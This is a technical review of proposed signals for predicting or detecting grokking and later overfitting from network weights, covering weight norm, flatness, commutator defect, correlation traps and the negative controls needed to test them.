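For most tasks, researchers do not know the rule a network should learn, so they have looked for measures that need only the weights and the training data. Prakash and Martin compared four such measures on their MNIST network, taking three from Golechha's (2024) work on grokking in real-world tasks.

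| Measure | Definition | Proposed sign of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | √(Σw²), summed over all weights w | A fall |
| Activation sparsity | Share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training examples | Levelling off before test accuracy rises |
| Absolute weight entropy | −Σ\|w\| ln\|w\| | A sharp fall |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | Σ q ln(q/q′), summed over training examples and possible answers | A low value |

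In the last definition, q is the probability the network assigns to an answer, and q′ is that probability after 10% of the weights are set to zero. The sum is small if removing those weights barely changes the network's outputs.

The weight norm is the measure most clearly shown to change early. In the network that Nanda's group studied, the sum of squared weights began to fall around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. For the other three measures, Prakash and Martin describe which way each one changes but not how many steps in advance.

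The norm does not change in the same direction in every network that groks. On the parity-matching task, Lin and Wang found that, on average over 30 runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau and began a sustained fall only around the time that test loss improved. In the MNIST runs without weight decay, it rose while the network learned to generalise. Prakash and Martin note that Golechha had seen the same. A falling norm is also not a reliable sign of a rule, since the norm could fall in run B too.

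Absolute weight entropy has a related weakness. It depends on the overall scale of the weights because their sizes, unlike the probabilities in an ordinary entropy, do not add up to 1. Halving a weight from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers its contribution to the sum from 0.23 to 0.15. Weight decay can therefore lower the measure without changing the network's predictions.

Prakash and Martin examined the measures during anti-grokking, the collapse in test accuracy after a network has generalised. They report that the measures tracked the two earlier phases, in which the network fitted its training data and then generalised, but did not clearly identify the collapse. Local circuit complexity stayed fairly flat, with some noise at the very end. Activation sparsity kept rising as test accuracy fell, and its value was similar at the peak of test accuracy and deep in the collapse. Its curve bent slightly near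 the peak, but it also bent in the run with weight decay, where test accuracy fell only a little.

An experimenter with a single checkpoint therefore could not tell from its sparsity whether the network generalises or has stopped generalising. The weight norm has the same problem in the runs without weight decay, because it grew during both the improvement and the decline.

This comparison covers only one kind of network on one dataset, and Prakash and Martin judged the curves by eye instead of fixing a detection rule in advance. They also acknowledge that sparsity and complexity change somewhat at the transition to anti-grokking. Martin developed the tool they recommend instead, which analyses weight matrices to detect correlation traps. Golechha proposed the measures as signs of approaching generalisation, so their failure to reveal its later loss does not refute the original claim. That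 failure does mean that the measures cannot separate run A from run D.

### Flatness without neural collapse

A network has found a flat solution if small changes to its weights hardly raise the training loss, and a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Researchers have long suspected that flat solutions generalise better. The simplest measures of flatness can mislead, because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured flatness without changing any output.

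Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used a measure called relative flatness, which corrects for such rescaling. They calculated it for the final layer as

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × Tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of outputs s and t.

Here wₛ is the list of weights leading to output s, and ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in wₛ and wₜ. The matrix Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to these two lists, and Tr adds up its diagonal entries. A low κ means a flat solution, despite the name.

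Flat solutions often appear together with neural collapse, in which the network's internal states for examples of the same class bunch tightly around a common average, far from the averages of other classes. Han's group measured this with

NCC = Σ (V_c + V_d) / (2‖μ_c − μ_d‖²), summed over all pairs of different classes c and d,

where μ_c is the average internal state for class c and V_c measures the spread around it. A low value means strong collapse.

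A grokking experiment compared the timing of neural collapse and relative flatness. A two-layer transformer was trained on half of a modular arithmetic table, and the results were averaged over three runs. Neural collapse started during memorisation, when its measure began to fall. Relative flatness stayed high until test accuracy was about to rise, then fell sharply as accuracy improved, so it gave no useful advance warning of generalisation.

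Han and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that discouraged neural collapse. The network's internal states became less and less clustered, but validation accuracy was as high as without the extra term. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without neural collapse, so the early appearance of neural collapse in grokking does not show that it causes generalisation.

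They then discouraged flatness in the same way. With this penalty applied throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy rose late, much as in grokking. On CIFAR-10, κ fell from about 2,210 just before they removed the penalty to 1.9 at the end of training.

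These experiments show that pushing a network towards sharp solutions can delay good generalisation. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that flatness is necessary. An accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The penalty also conflicts with cross-entropy, which rewards confident predictions, so it may have interfered with learning in other ways. After removing the penalty, the researchers used standard regularisation to help the network recover. In the text they call flatness "potentially necessary", which describes the result better than the title does.

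Flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. Han's group prove that if neural collapse is complete on the training data, κ approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. The proof places no condition on the test examples, so a network that has memorised random labels, as in run B, could in principle also reach a low κ. They recognise this problem and also require the network's internal features for the training examples to represent the wider data well, which is hard to check without held-out examples. They also report that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve accuracy much.

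### Curvature and the order of updates

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, makes a stronger claim about timing. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied ridge regression.) The measure compares two ways of making the same pair of training updates. Starting from the same weights, the experimenter makes one update on a small batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. The experimenter then returns to the starting weights and uses the batches in the opposite order. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights, the commutator defect is

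defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches at the starting weights and η is the step size. If the loss had no curvature, each batch would have the same gradient everywhere, so the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. The calculation requires neither test data nor the rule.

Xu defines the onset as the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In earlier work on six operations modulo 97, Xu found that the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. The newer paper adds two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. The onset preceded generalisation by 800 to 112,000 steps on SCAN and by 200 to 65,000 on Dyck. One of the 12 SCAN runs that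 generalised had no detectable onset.

An early onset of the defect does not by itself show when a run will generalise. At one learning rate, two SCAN runs both had their onset at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu also fits a formula to the SCAN runs, in which the lead is 0.149 × T^1.18 and T is the step at which the network generalises. The formula requires T as an input, so it cannot be used directly to predict T. An exponent above 1 can arise even if the onset comes at the same step in every run, because the lead is then T minus a constant, which rises more steeply than T on a logarithmic plot. For the slowest SCAN run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is more than the 115,000 steps the run took to generalise.

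The defect can also rise without any increase in curvature. For small steps, the numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and the denominator to the square of that size, so halving both gradients doubles the defect if the curvature stays the same. Gradients shrink in any network that fits its training data closely, whether or not it will generalise. Consistent with this, Xu reports that the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic runs that did not grok. That is well above the tenfold rise that the onset rule requires, though the rule's additional minimum of 20 may exclude some of these runs. A large rise alone would therefore not distinguish run A from run B.

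Xu suggests that the direction of the difference between θ_AB and θ_BA is more specific than its size. On Dyck, just before generalisation, this difference lined up two to three times as strongly with directions the network was using for learning as with random directions. Runs without weight decay did not show this stronger alignment.

To test whether curvature plays a causal role, Xu tried to increase or suppress these effects during training. The results varied by task.

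| Task | Increasing the defect | Suppressing updates outside the learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | No effect | Prevented generalisation |
| SCAN | Mild noise: generalised at about step 8,500, against 9,500 to 17,500 normally. One large push: no generalisation within the budget | Delayed or prevented generalisation |
| Dyck | Generalised at about step 1,500 after one large push, against 2,900 normally | Delayed generalisation |

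Xu concludes that the suppressed movement is necessary for grokking on all three tasks. But suppression removes part of the training update, which could slow learning regardless of curvature. Increasing the defect is a more direct test, and it made no difference in modular arithmetic, where researchers understand the rule best. These interventions can therefore change the timing of grokking on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that curvature itself is responsible.

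Other geometric signals depend even more on the task. Xu measured how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. On Dyck and modular arithmetic, this share began to fall before the network generalised, but on SCAN it kept rising through the transition.

### Internal signals in language models

Language models can also change internally before their abilities change. In a study described by Barez and colleagues, models trained to fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow sentence structure before their scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the two are linked than timing alone. In another study, the parts of the network that retrieve facts formed while factual knowledge was on a plateau, just before it improved rapidly.

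Neither result shows that restricted loss or any other measure from grokking experiments would work in pretraining. Barez's group found no study in which the quantitative results carried over to large-scale pretraining. They also found that nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from signals that researchers chose after they knew when the behaviour had changed.

In a prospective test, researchers would have to fix the measure, the threshold and the predicted step before training ends. They would also have to include runs like B and C, because false alarms cannot occur if every network tested eventually generalises.

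## Detecting overfitting from shuffled weight matrices

On the MNIST network, measures such as activation sparsity and the weight norm could not distinguish a plateau from a later collapse. Someone who has only the final weights, without test data or an accuracy log, needs another way to tell run D from run A. Prakash and Martin propose counting correlation traps, the unusually large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling the entries of a weight matrix. In their experiments, traps were absent or rare until test accuracy began to fall, and then multiplied.

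### What shuffling should remove

The weights of a layer form a table W with N rows and M columns, where N is the larger number. The test uses the M eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW / N.

The sum of the eigenvalues depends only on the sizes of the weights, but the individual eigenvalues also depend on where the weights sit in the matrix. One very large eigenvalue usually means that many rows repeat the same pattern. Learning produces such patterns, so large eigenvalues are normal in a trained layer.

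A table the size of the first MNIST layer has 784 rows for the pixels and 200 columns for the neurons. If it contains equal numbers of +1s and −1s, and every row is either one fixed pattern or that pattern with its signs reversed, one eigenvalue is 200 and the other 199 are zero. Shuffling all 156,800 entries keeps the same numbers in the table but removes the pattern its rows shared. The eigenvalues still average 1, but now lie between about 0.24 and 2.27.

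Those limits come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes large tables of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The eigenvalues of such a table spread over the range

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² to σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

WeightWatcher, the program that Prakash and Martin use, applies this baseline to each layer in four steps:

1. Move every entry of W to a random place in the table.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
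3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the bulk of these eigenvalues, which gives an estimate of σ².
4. Count the eigenvalues above the upper limit, after allowing for the small chance variation expected in the largest one.

If a layer's large eigenvalues came only from the arrangement of its weights, the count after shuffling should be zero. But shuffling doesn't change the weights' values, so large eigenvalues caused by unusual values can remain. For example, if the weights have a nonzero average, every row still shares it after shuffling. In a matrix of this size, an average of a fifth of the standard deviation produces an eigenvalue of about 9σ², far above the limit of 2.27σ².

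The effect of a single huge weight also survives shuffling, because the weight dominates whichever row and column it lands in. Prakash and Martin prove that one weight is enough for this if its magnitude exceeds σ(√N + √M), which is about 42 standard deviations in the first MNIST layer. The starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.165 after eightfold scaling. If that spread had not changed, the threshold would be about 7. The collapsed network had a weight of −14.8, about twice that in magnitude.

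The name "correlation trap" comes from Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, a theory of how individual layers contribute to generalisation. They suggest that such anomalies may "trap" the correlations between weights and prevent them from forming the broad range of large eigenvalues seen in well-trained layers. When they deliberately produced traps by raising the learning rate or using fewer examples per update, the affected networks performed worse. They say they do not fully understand where traps come from, and they do not claim that every trap harms generalisation.

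### The exponent α as a second signal

Prakash and Martin's secondary signal comes from the original table, before any shuffling. In many trained layers, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ is roughly proportional to

λ^(−α).

A smaller exponent α means that more eigenvalues are extremely large. The share of eigenvalues in this tail that are more than ten times the tail's starting value is 10^(1−α), which is 1% for α = 3, 10% for α = 2 and 32% for α = 1.5. The estimate of α is sensitive to where the program sets the start of the tail.

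According to the theory, α is close to 2 in the best-trained layers and below 2 in overfitted ones. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, connects this boundary to the average of a power law, which is infinite if the power law continues without limit and α is 2 or less. A few extreme values then dominate the average of any sample, and one sample may look very different from another. A real layer has a finite number of finite eigenvalues, so this argument motivates the threshold but does not prove that a layer below it has overfitted.

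The upper end of the healthy range is less definite. Prakash and Martin put it at 5 or 6, while *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), which uses α for a different purpose, gives 4.

| Average α | Before generalisation | After generalisation | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

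In their first paper, which covered only MNIST, Prakash and Martin wrote that α alone could identify all three phases. The modular addition results contradict this, because α returned almost to its value before generalisation. Four of the eight matrices had an α below 2 while the network generalised well, and none did after the collapse. A rule that treats values below 2 as overfitting would therefore have flagged the network while it generalised well but not after it collapsed.

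Prakash and Martin warn that traps distort the fit, so α may be unreliable in a collapsed network. They now treat the trap count as the main signal. Even on MNIST, Martin reports that α fell below 2 only after the first trap had formed and test accuracy had begun to drop, so α gave no early warning of the collapse.

### Counts before and after the collapse

The trap counts separate the phases much more clearly. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

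| Average number of traps | Before generalisation | After generalisation | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 ± 1.6 |

In modular addition, every matrix had between three and seven traps after the collapse. In the GPT-2-style model, traps appeared around when test loss began to rise from its minimum. With weight decay, the MNIST network had fewer traps and lost much less accuracy. This fits the proposed link but does not show whether the traps caused the accuracy loss or the reverse.

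A checkpoint from before generalisation can help tell run D from run A only if the network has already fitted its training data. The modular addition networks had reached 100% training accuracy by then, and they had no traps. The MNIST counts in the table come from about step 100,000, when training accuracy had levelled off. Prakash and Martin also found no traps before generalisation in the MNIST runs with differently scaled starting weights, but training accuracy averaged 73% in that phase, which makes it a poor match for run A.

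A healthy network can have a few traps. In one robustness check, Prakash and Martin took five MNIST checkpoints from each phase and shuffled each one 25 times. The average number of traps across three layers was zero before generalisation, 2.3 while the network generalised and 34 during the collapse. The network with weight decay, whose accuracy had only dipped slightly, had three traps in its first two layers. A total of two or three is therefore ambiguous, but totals above 30 occurred only in collapsed networks.

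That total of 34 is also hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The last MNIST layer has ten outputs, so it can contribute at most ten eigenvalues. That leaves at least 24 traps for the first two layers, compared with the table's average of 8.5. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.6, but a threshold chosen from one set of figures might not suit the other.

None of these experiments included random labels or a training set too small to reveal the rule, and Prakash and Martin do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces traps. A count of zero traps is therefore evidence against run D, but it does not help an experimenter tell runs A, B and C apart.

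Shuffling also destroys any evidence of what happened to the rule, so Prakash and Martin looked for regular waves in the weights that represent the input numbers for modular addition. They compared three checkpoints with test accuracies of 13%, 100% and 60%. The six strongest frequencies were the same in all three, but they accounted for 28%, 89% and 12% of the total strength, respectively. If all frequencies were equally strong, six of them would account for about 5%. The collapsed network therefore still had traces of the rule, along with much more irregular variation.

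### Do traps come from a few large weights?

Prakash and Martin tested simpler explanations on the final MNIST checkpoint. They changed the weights in various ways and then counted the traps in all three layers over 50 new shuffles.

| Change made before shuffling | Total traps |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 ± 2.4 |
| Subtract each layer's average weight | 36.4 ± 1.8 |
| Adjust the largest weights, by the same overall amount as in trap removal | 37.6 ± 2.4 |
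| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 ± 3.6 |

The small variation in the first row shows that the count does not depend on one particular shuffle. Drawing each entry at random from the layer's weights, so that some values repeat and others are left out, gave almost the same counts as shuffling.

Subtracting the average removed fewer than two traps. This rules out a shifted average as the main cause of traps, although *SETOL* and the earlier anti-grokking paper both linked the two.

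The results for large weights are less clear. In each layer, the number of weights edited equalled the number of traps, so the last row involves only about 38 of the network's roughly 199,000 weights. Setting these to zero removed 40% of the traps. Prakash and Martin conclude that traps are more complex than a few large weights, which is correct if they mean that these 38 weights do not explain all the traps.

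But large weights remain the most likely explanation. Shuffling preserves only the list of values, so a trap that keeps appearing across repeated shuffles must reflect something about that list. Once the average has been ruled out, the obvious candidate is an excess of extreme values, which could involve hundreds of weights. The name is misleading because a trap is evidence of unusual weight sizes, not of correlations between weights.

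If so, counting extreme weights might detect the collapse equally well. Prakash and Martin reply that the distribution of weights has no standard shape, so there is no obvious cutoff for calling a weight extreme, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law supplies a threshold. Having a threshold is convenient, but it does not show that the trap count is more accurate.

They also measured how well the whole set of shuffled eigenvalues fitted the random baseline, using the largest gap between the actual and predicted share of eigenvalues below any given value. For comparison, they calculated the same gap for 1,000 random matrices of the same size.

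| Training step | Average gap in the first MNIST layer | Share of random matrices with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.2% | About 11% |
| 66,667 | 1.1% | About 94% |
| 10,000,000 | 13.5% | None of 1,000 |

The comparison with simulated matrices was necessary because the standard significance test assumes independent observations, and a matrix's eigenvalues are not independent. When Prakash and Martin applied the test to 1,000 purely random matrices, it gave a nearly perfect fit every time. The near-perfect scores in their earlier papers were therefore weak evidence.

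The new comparison confirms that the collapsed layer is abnormal. Removing the traps and refitting the curve still left a gap of 7.6%, larger than in any of the random matrices, so the abnormality is not limited to a few eigenvalues. However, the checkpoint at step 140 is a poor substitute for run A because the network had barely begun to train.

### Ranking traps with random inputs

A trap may have no effect on a network's answers. To estimate its influence without data, Prakash and Martin record where each weight moves during the shuffle. They then shrink or replace the part of the shuffled matrix that produces the trap, return every entry to its original place and run the edited network on random inputs. These inputs are noise with the same average brightness and variance as the real images for MNIST, and random token sequences for the other two networks.

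The score for a trap is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after the edit. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the divergence for one input is

½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

summed over the possible answers. It is zero if the edit changes nothing and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Scoring the traps with random inputs gave a similar ranking to scoring them with real images. For the 36 traps this test found at the final MNIST checkpoint, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between the scores and the change in test error after removing each trap was 0.85 for MNIST, 0.90 for modular addition and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style model.

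A high score means that a trap affects the network's answers, but the effect could be good or bad. Suppose a network gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 3 a probability of 0.1, and removing a trap swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is the same whatever the image shows, but removing the trap corrects the answer if the image is a 3 and makes it wrong if the image is a 5.

Prakash and Martin state this exactly for cross-entropy loss. If z stands for the logits, removing a trap changes the expected loss by the average of

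Σ (p − y) × (change in z) + Σ p ln(p/q),

where y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The second sum is never negative, and anyone can calculate it without labels. The first depends on the correct answers, and removal helps only if its average is negative enough to outweigh the second. Labelled examples are therefore necessary to sort traps into harmful ones, useful ones and ones that make no difference.

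Random inputs can also miss behaviour that appears only on real data, though they do trigger the collapsed MNIST network's bias towards the digit 5. When Prakash and Martin replaced a trap direction in the first layer with a random direction of the same size, this bias became much weaker on the real test images. This is direct evidence that at least one trap influenced the network's mistakes.

### Removing traps during training

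The strongest evidence that traps do harm comes from continued training. Prakash and Martin took the collapsed MNIST checkpoint, with a test accuracy of 50.3%, and trained three copies of it for another 3,000 passes. They trained the first as usual and removed traps from the second during training. In the third, they edited the largest weights instead, matching the number and overall size of the edits made to the second.

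| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Remaining traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.9% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Removing traps | 64.5% | 100% | 2.2 |

Trap removal raised test accuracy by about 14 percentage points and corrected the remaining training errors. Ordinary training hardly changed anything, so the extra training passes do not explain the improvement. The differences between the three treatments are far larger than chance variation on the test set. All three started from the same checkpoint of one network, and another collapsed network might respond differently.

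Editing the largest weights achieved about 60% of the gain. This again suggests that much of the damage comes from extreme weights, which can be found without eigenvalues. When Prakash and Martin returned a trap's entries to their original places, they found that the trap involved both very large weights and smaller ones. Trap removal may work better because it reaches more of the affected weights. Shrinking more of the extreme weights would test this.

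Removing the traps also left test accuracy well below its earlier peak. In the related MNIST runs, test accuracy averaged 89% after generalisation. If this network had reached a similar level, trap removal recovered little more than a third of the lost accuracy. Either the traps caused only part of the decline, or the network had lost useful structure that removing the traps could not restore.

### Independent tests and large language models

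The published tests of correlation traps come from a small group of researchers. Martin is an author of every trap study described here, and he also created WeightWatcher, according to Practical AI's *Evaluating models without test data*. His paper on the theory of α reuses the MNIST experiment, so it is not a replication. No outside group appears to have tested whether traps identify collapsed networks.

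The program is open source, and the basic calculation is simple enough for others to code themselves. In the most useful replication, researchers would set a threshold for the trap count in advance and apply it to networks whose test accuracy the person counting does not know. They would need to include healthy networks trained for equally long, because otherwise the count might only reflect the length of training.

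Prakash and Martin also found traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, in some cases in large numbers. In their earlier paper, they report that unusually many layers in these models have an α below 2. This alone is not a sign of poor generalisation, because the modular addition network also had such layers when it generalised best.

In the abstract of the newer paper, Prakash and Martin write that the traps in large models indicate "potentially harmful overfitting", but in the limitations section they more cautiously describe the counts as screening evidence that does not establish harm. They did not measure how these traps affect the models' outputs, even with random inputs. To find out whether the traps do harm, researchers would have to remove them and compare the models' answers to new, labelled questions before and after.

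## Negative controls and interventions

A negative control is a run or comparison in which the effect should be absent. If the signal appears there anyway, something other than the effect can produce it. In Prakash and Martin's main experiments, correlation traps multiplied as networks lost a rule they had learned. But those experiments included no network that trained for just as long and never generalised, so the traps might only be a sign of very long training.

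A good control matches the run of interest in every factor that could produce the signal, except the one under test. For a proposed sign of approaching generalisation, these factors include the network, the optimiser, the number of training steps, the training accuracy and the weight norm. No single run can match all of them, because removing the rule or some of the data also changes how the weights develop. Researchers therefore need several controls, each excluding a different explanation.

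| Control | Explanation it excludes if the signal or effect is absent | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Fitting any labels is enough | Weight norm, time needed to fit the data |
| Too few examples | A rule in the labels is enough | Number of answers to store |
| No weight decay | A rule and plenty of data are enough | Weight norm |
| Equal training time | The signal drifts with the number of steps | Weight norm |
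| Equal weight norm | The size of the weights is enough | Side effects of rescaling the weights |
| Shuffled groupings | Any added loss of the same form is enough | Difficulty of the grouping |
| Edits of equal size | Any edit this large is enough | Which weights the edit reaches |

### Random labels

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, used random labels to test a measure of shape. They treated the weights representing each input number as a point in space and connected all points closer than a certain distance. As this distance grows, loops form among the connected points and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the distance at which it fills in minus the distance at which it forms. In small transformers learning addition modulo 197, the largest persistence rose from about 0.08 on the plateau before generalisation to between 0.20 and 0.25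 afterwards, which is consistent with the network arranging the numbers in a circle.

For the control, the researchers permuted some of the training labels and trained every network for 60,000 steps. With up to 10% of the labels permuted, the transformers still generalised, and the rank correlation between the largest persistence and test accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.80. With 20% permuted, the transformers did not generalise and the correlation was 0.08.

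The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most measures will correlate little with test accuracy when it hardly changes. It matters more whether persistence itself still rises. Tang and colleagues report that the rise weakened as they permuted more labels, which supports a link with generalisation. But in the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the shape did, so the measure gave no early warning.

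Other plausible measures fail this control. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, Majhi (2026) measured how much a network's internal states for different image classes overlap, on a scale where 0 is complete separation and 1 is the overlap expected from random classes. An image classifier that had memorised random labels scored 0.26 in its last stage on its training images, with all 45 pairs of classes clearly separated, although its test accuracy was at chance. A network can therefore separate its training classes well through memorisation alone.

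### A rule that the network does not learn

Random labels remove the rule altogether, so they cannot show whether a signal depends on the data having a learnable rule or on the network having learned it. Telling these apart requires a control network that trains on correct labels but does not generalise. Training on too few examples, as in run C, can produce one, but the network then also has fewer answers to store. The mirrored split that Tian and colleagues used avoids this problem because it has as many training pairs as an ordinary half of the table.

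Removing weight decay keeps the data unchanged but does not reliably prevent generalisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) describes a network trained with squared error that generalised at the same step with and without weight decay. An experimenter therefore has to check that each control fails to generalise.

A search over training settings can also supply controls. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on addition modulo 23 and uses accuracy to classify each run as grokking, memorisation, forgetting or failure to fit the data. Its example grokking run reached 90% test accuracy after 8,300 updates. In its example memorisation run, the product of learning rate and weight decay was about a tenth as large. If the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to this product, the memorising network would need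 about 81,000 updates to reach the same accuracy, so it would be a sound control only if it was trained well past that point without generalising.

### Equal time, equal norm and edits of equal size

Many quantities inside a network change during training whether or not the network generalises. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) tests an estimate computed from the log of the weight norm. The estimate changes in grokking runs, but it also varies in a control run whose validation accuracy stays low. The paper then looks for calculation settings that make the estimate dip deeper in every grokking run than in any control. The paper chooses these settings after the outcomes are known, so they need to be tested on new runs.

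The weight norm needs its own control because it is closely tied to the timing of grokking. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same weight decay generalised when their norm reached 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1, although their learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten and their waiting times by a factor of seven. Any measure that simply falls with the norm would seem to predict generalisation in such networks.

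Edits and directions need controls of equal size. Prakash and Martin compared trap removal with equally large edits to the biggest weights. Xu made a similar comparison for the difference in weights that results from swapping the order of two training updates. In modular arithmetic, the few directions in which the weights had mainly moved captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of this difference as random directions did. The difference still lay almost entirely outside those main directions, but this means little because a random vector would too. In a network with 290,000 weights, ten random directions capture only about √(10/290,000), or 0.6%, of a random vector's length.

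### A change of size that looks like a change of shape

Persistence depends on size as well as shape. If a loop forms at distance 1 and fills in at distance 3, its persistence is 2. Halving every coordinate halves both distances, so the persistence falls to 1 although the shape is the same. Tang and colleagues centred and normalised their points first, but not every study does.

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, measured the total persistence of loops in the internal states of small transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication. This total fell during generalisation in 10 of 12 runs. They caution that the fall has not been shown to persist once scale is removed, so the internal states may just have shrunk. The calculation requires checkpoints with at least 99% test accuracy, which excludes runs that never generalise.

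Majhi shows that changes in scale can badly distort a measure of class overlap. Majhi made 12,375 comparisons of overlap between successive checkpoints of five image classifiers. With a measure in units of length, 5,633 changes were statistically significant. The internal states were spreading out during the first epoch, so all 1,125 significant changes in that epoch were increases in measured overlap, even though the classes were separating. After Majhi divided the measure by the range of distances examined, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases.

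Comparing two groups of examples within one network keeps training time and weight norm equal. Sun and colleagues did this for an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. By epoch 50, loop persistence was 29–37% higher among the mislabelled training images than among the correctly labelled ones, and 23–28% higher by a measure that ignores overall scale. But the difference disappeared when they subtracted the persistence expected from random points with the same average and spread in each class. The loops may therefore reflect only how widely the states are spread.

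In five sets of experiments, the average size of the internal states, a simpler measure than raw persistence, tracked the amount of label noise slightly better. It explained 94% of the variation on average, compared with 91% for raw persistence.

### Is the plateau a fair control for late collapse?

Prakash and Martin call the plateau before generalisation a "natural negative control" for the later collapse. It is useful because no traps appear during the plateau, which shows that fitting the same training data does not by itself produce them.

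But the plateau comes much earlier than the collapse. On MNIST, the plateau checkpoint is from about step 100,000 and the collapse checkpoint is from step 10 million, and without weight decay the weight norm grew in between. Prakash and Martin partly address this difference in norm by varying the size of the starting weights, which changed the norms without producing traps before the collapse. The collapse checkpoint has also had about 100 times as much training, which remains a possible cause.

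The missing control is a run that trains for 10 million steps and never generalises. An experimenter could give the 1,000 MNIST images random labels and keep everything else the same. If traps appeared at a similar rate, they would be a sign of long training after the data are fitted. If none appeared, the link between traps and lost generalisation would be much stronger. The experimenter should also record the weight norm, since storing random labels may require larger weights.

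A second useful control would be a network that trains for just as long and continues to generalise. The MNIST run with weight decay comes close, since its accuracy drops only slightly and it has few traps. But weight decay also limits the growth of the weights, so this run cannot separate the effect of training time from that of weight norm.

### Adding the right or the wrong structure

Observing a signal cannot show that it causes generalisation. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened by pushing networks towards different internal structures. The setting matches run A, with a one-layer transformer. Each network trained for up to 50,000 epochs and counted as having generalised once test accuracy reached 95% in three consecutive measurements.

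Howe sorted the training pairs into 97 groups of about 29 and added a second term to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + strength × grouping loss.

The grouping loss is low when the network's internal states are similar within a group and different between groups. For training example i, it is the average, over the other members q of its group, of

−ln [ e^(zᵢ·z_q / 0.1) / Σ e^(zᵢ·zₐ / 0.1) ],

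where z is an example's internal state, reduced to 64 numbers and scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all other training examples a.

The three versions differed only in how they grouped the input pairs. The true grouping puts (60, 50) with (20, 90), because both sums equal 13 modulo 97. This grouping adds no information, since the training labels already contain these answers. The related but wrong grouping uses a − b, so (60, 50) goes with (20, 10). The random grouping keeps the group sizes but assigns the pairs arbitrarily.

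A fourth condition controlled for the weight norm, which the grouping loss raised from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe recorded the norm throughout each run with the true grouping, then trained a copy with the same starting weights on cross-entropy alone, rescaling its weights at every step to match the recorded norm. Howe also tested Grokfast, an existing method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

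| Training | Runs that generalised | Median epoch | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| Grokfast | 5 of 5 | 16,150 | 10,300 |
| True grouping, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| True grouping, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| True grouping, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Related wrong grouping | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
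| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | Above 50,000 | None |
| Matched weight norm | 0 of 15 | Above 50,000 | None |

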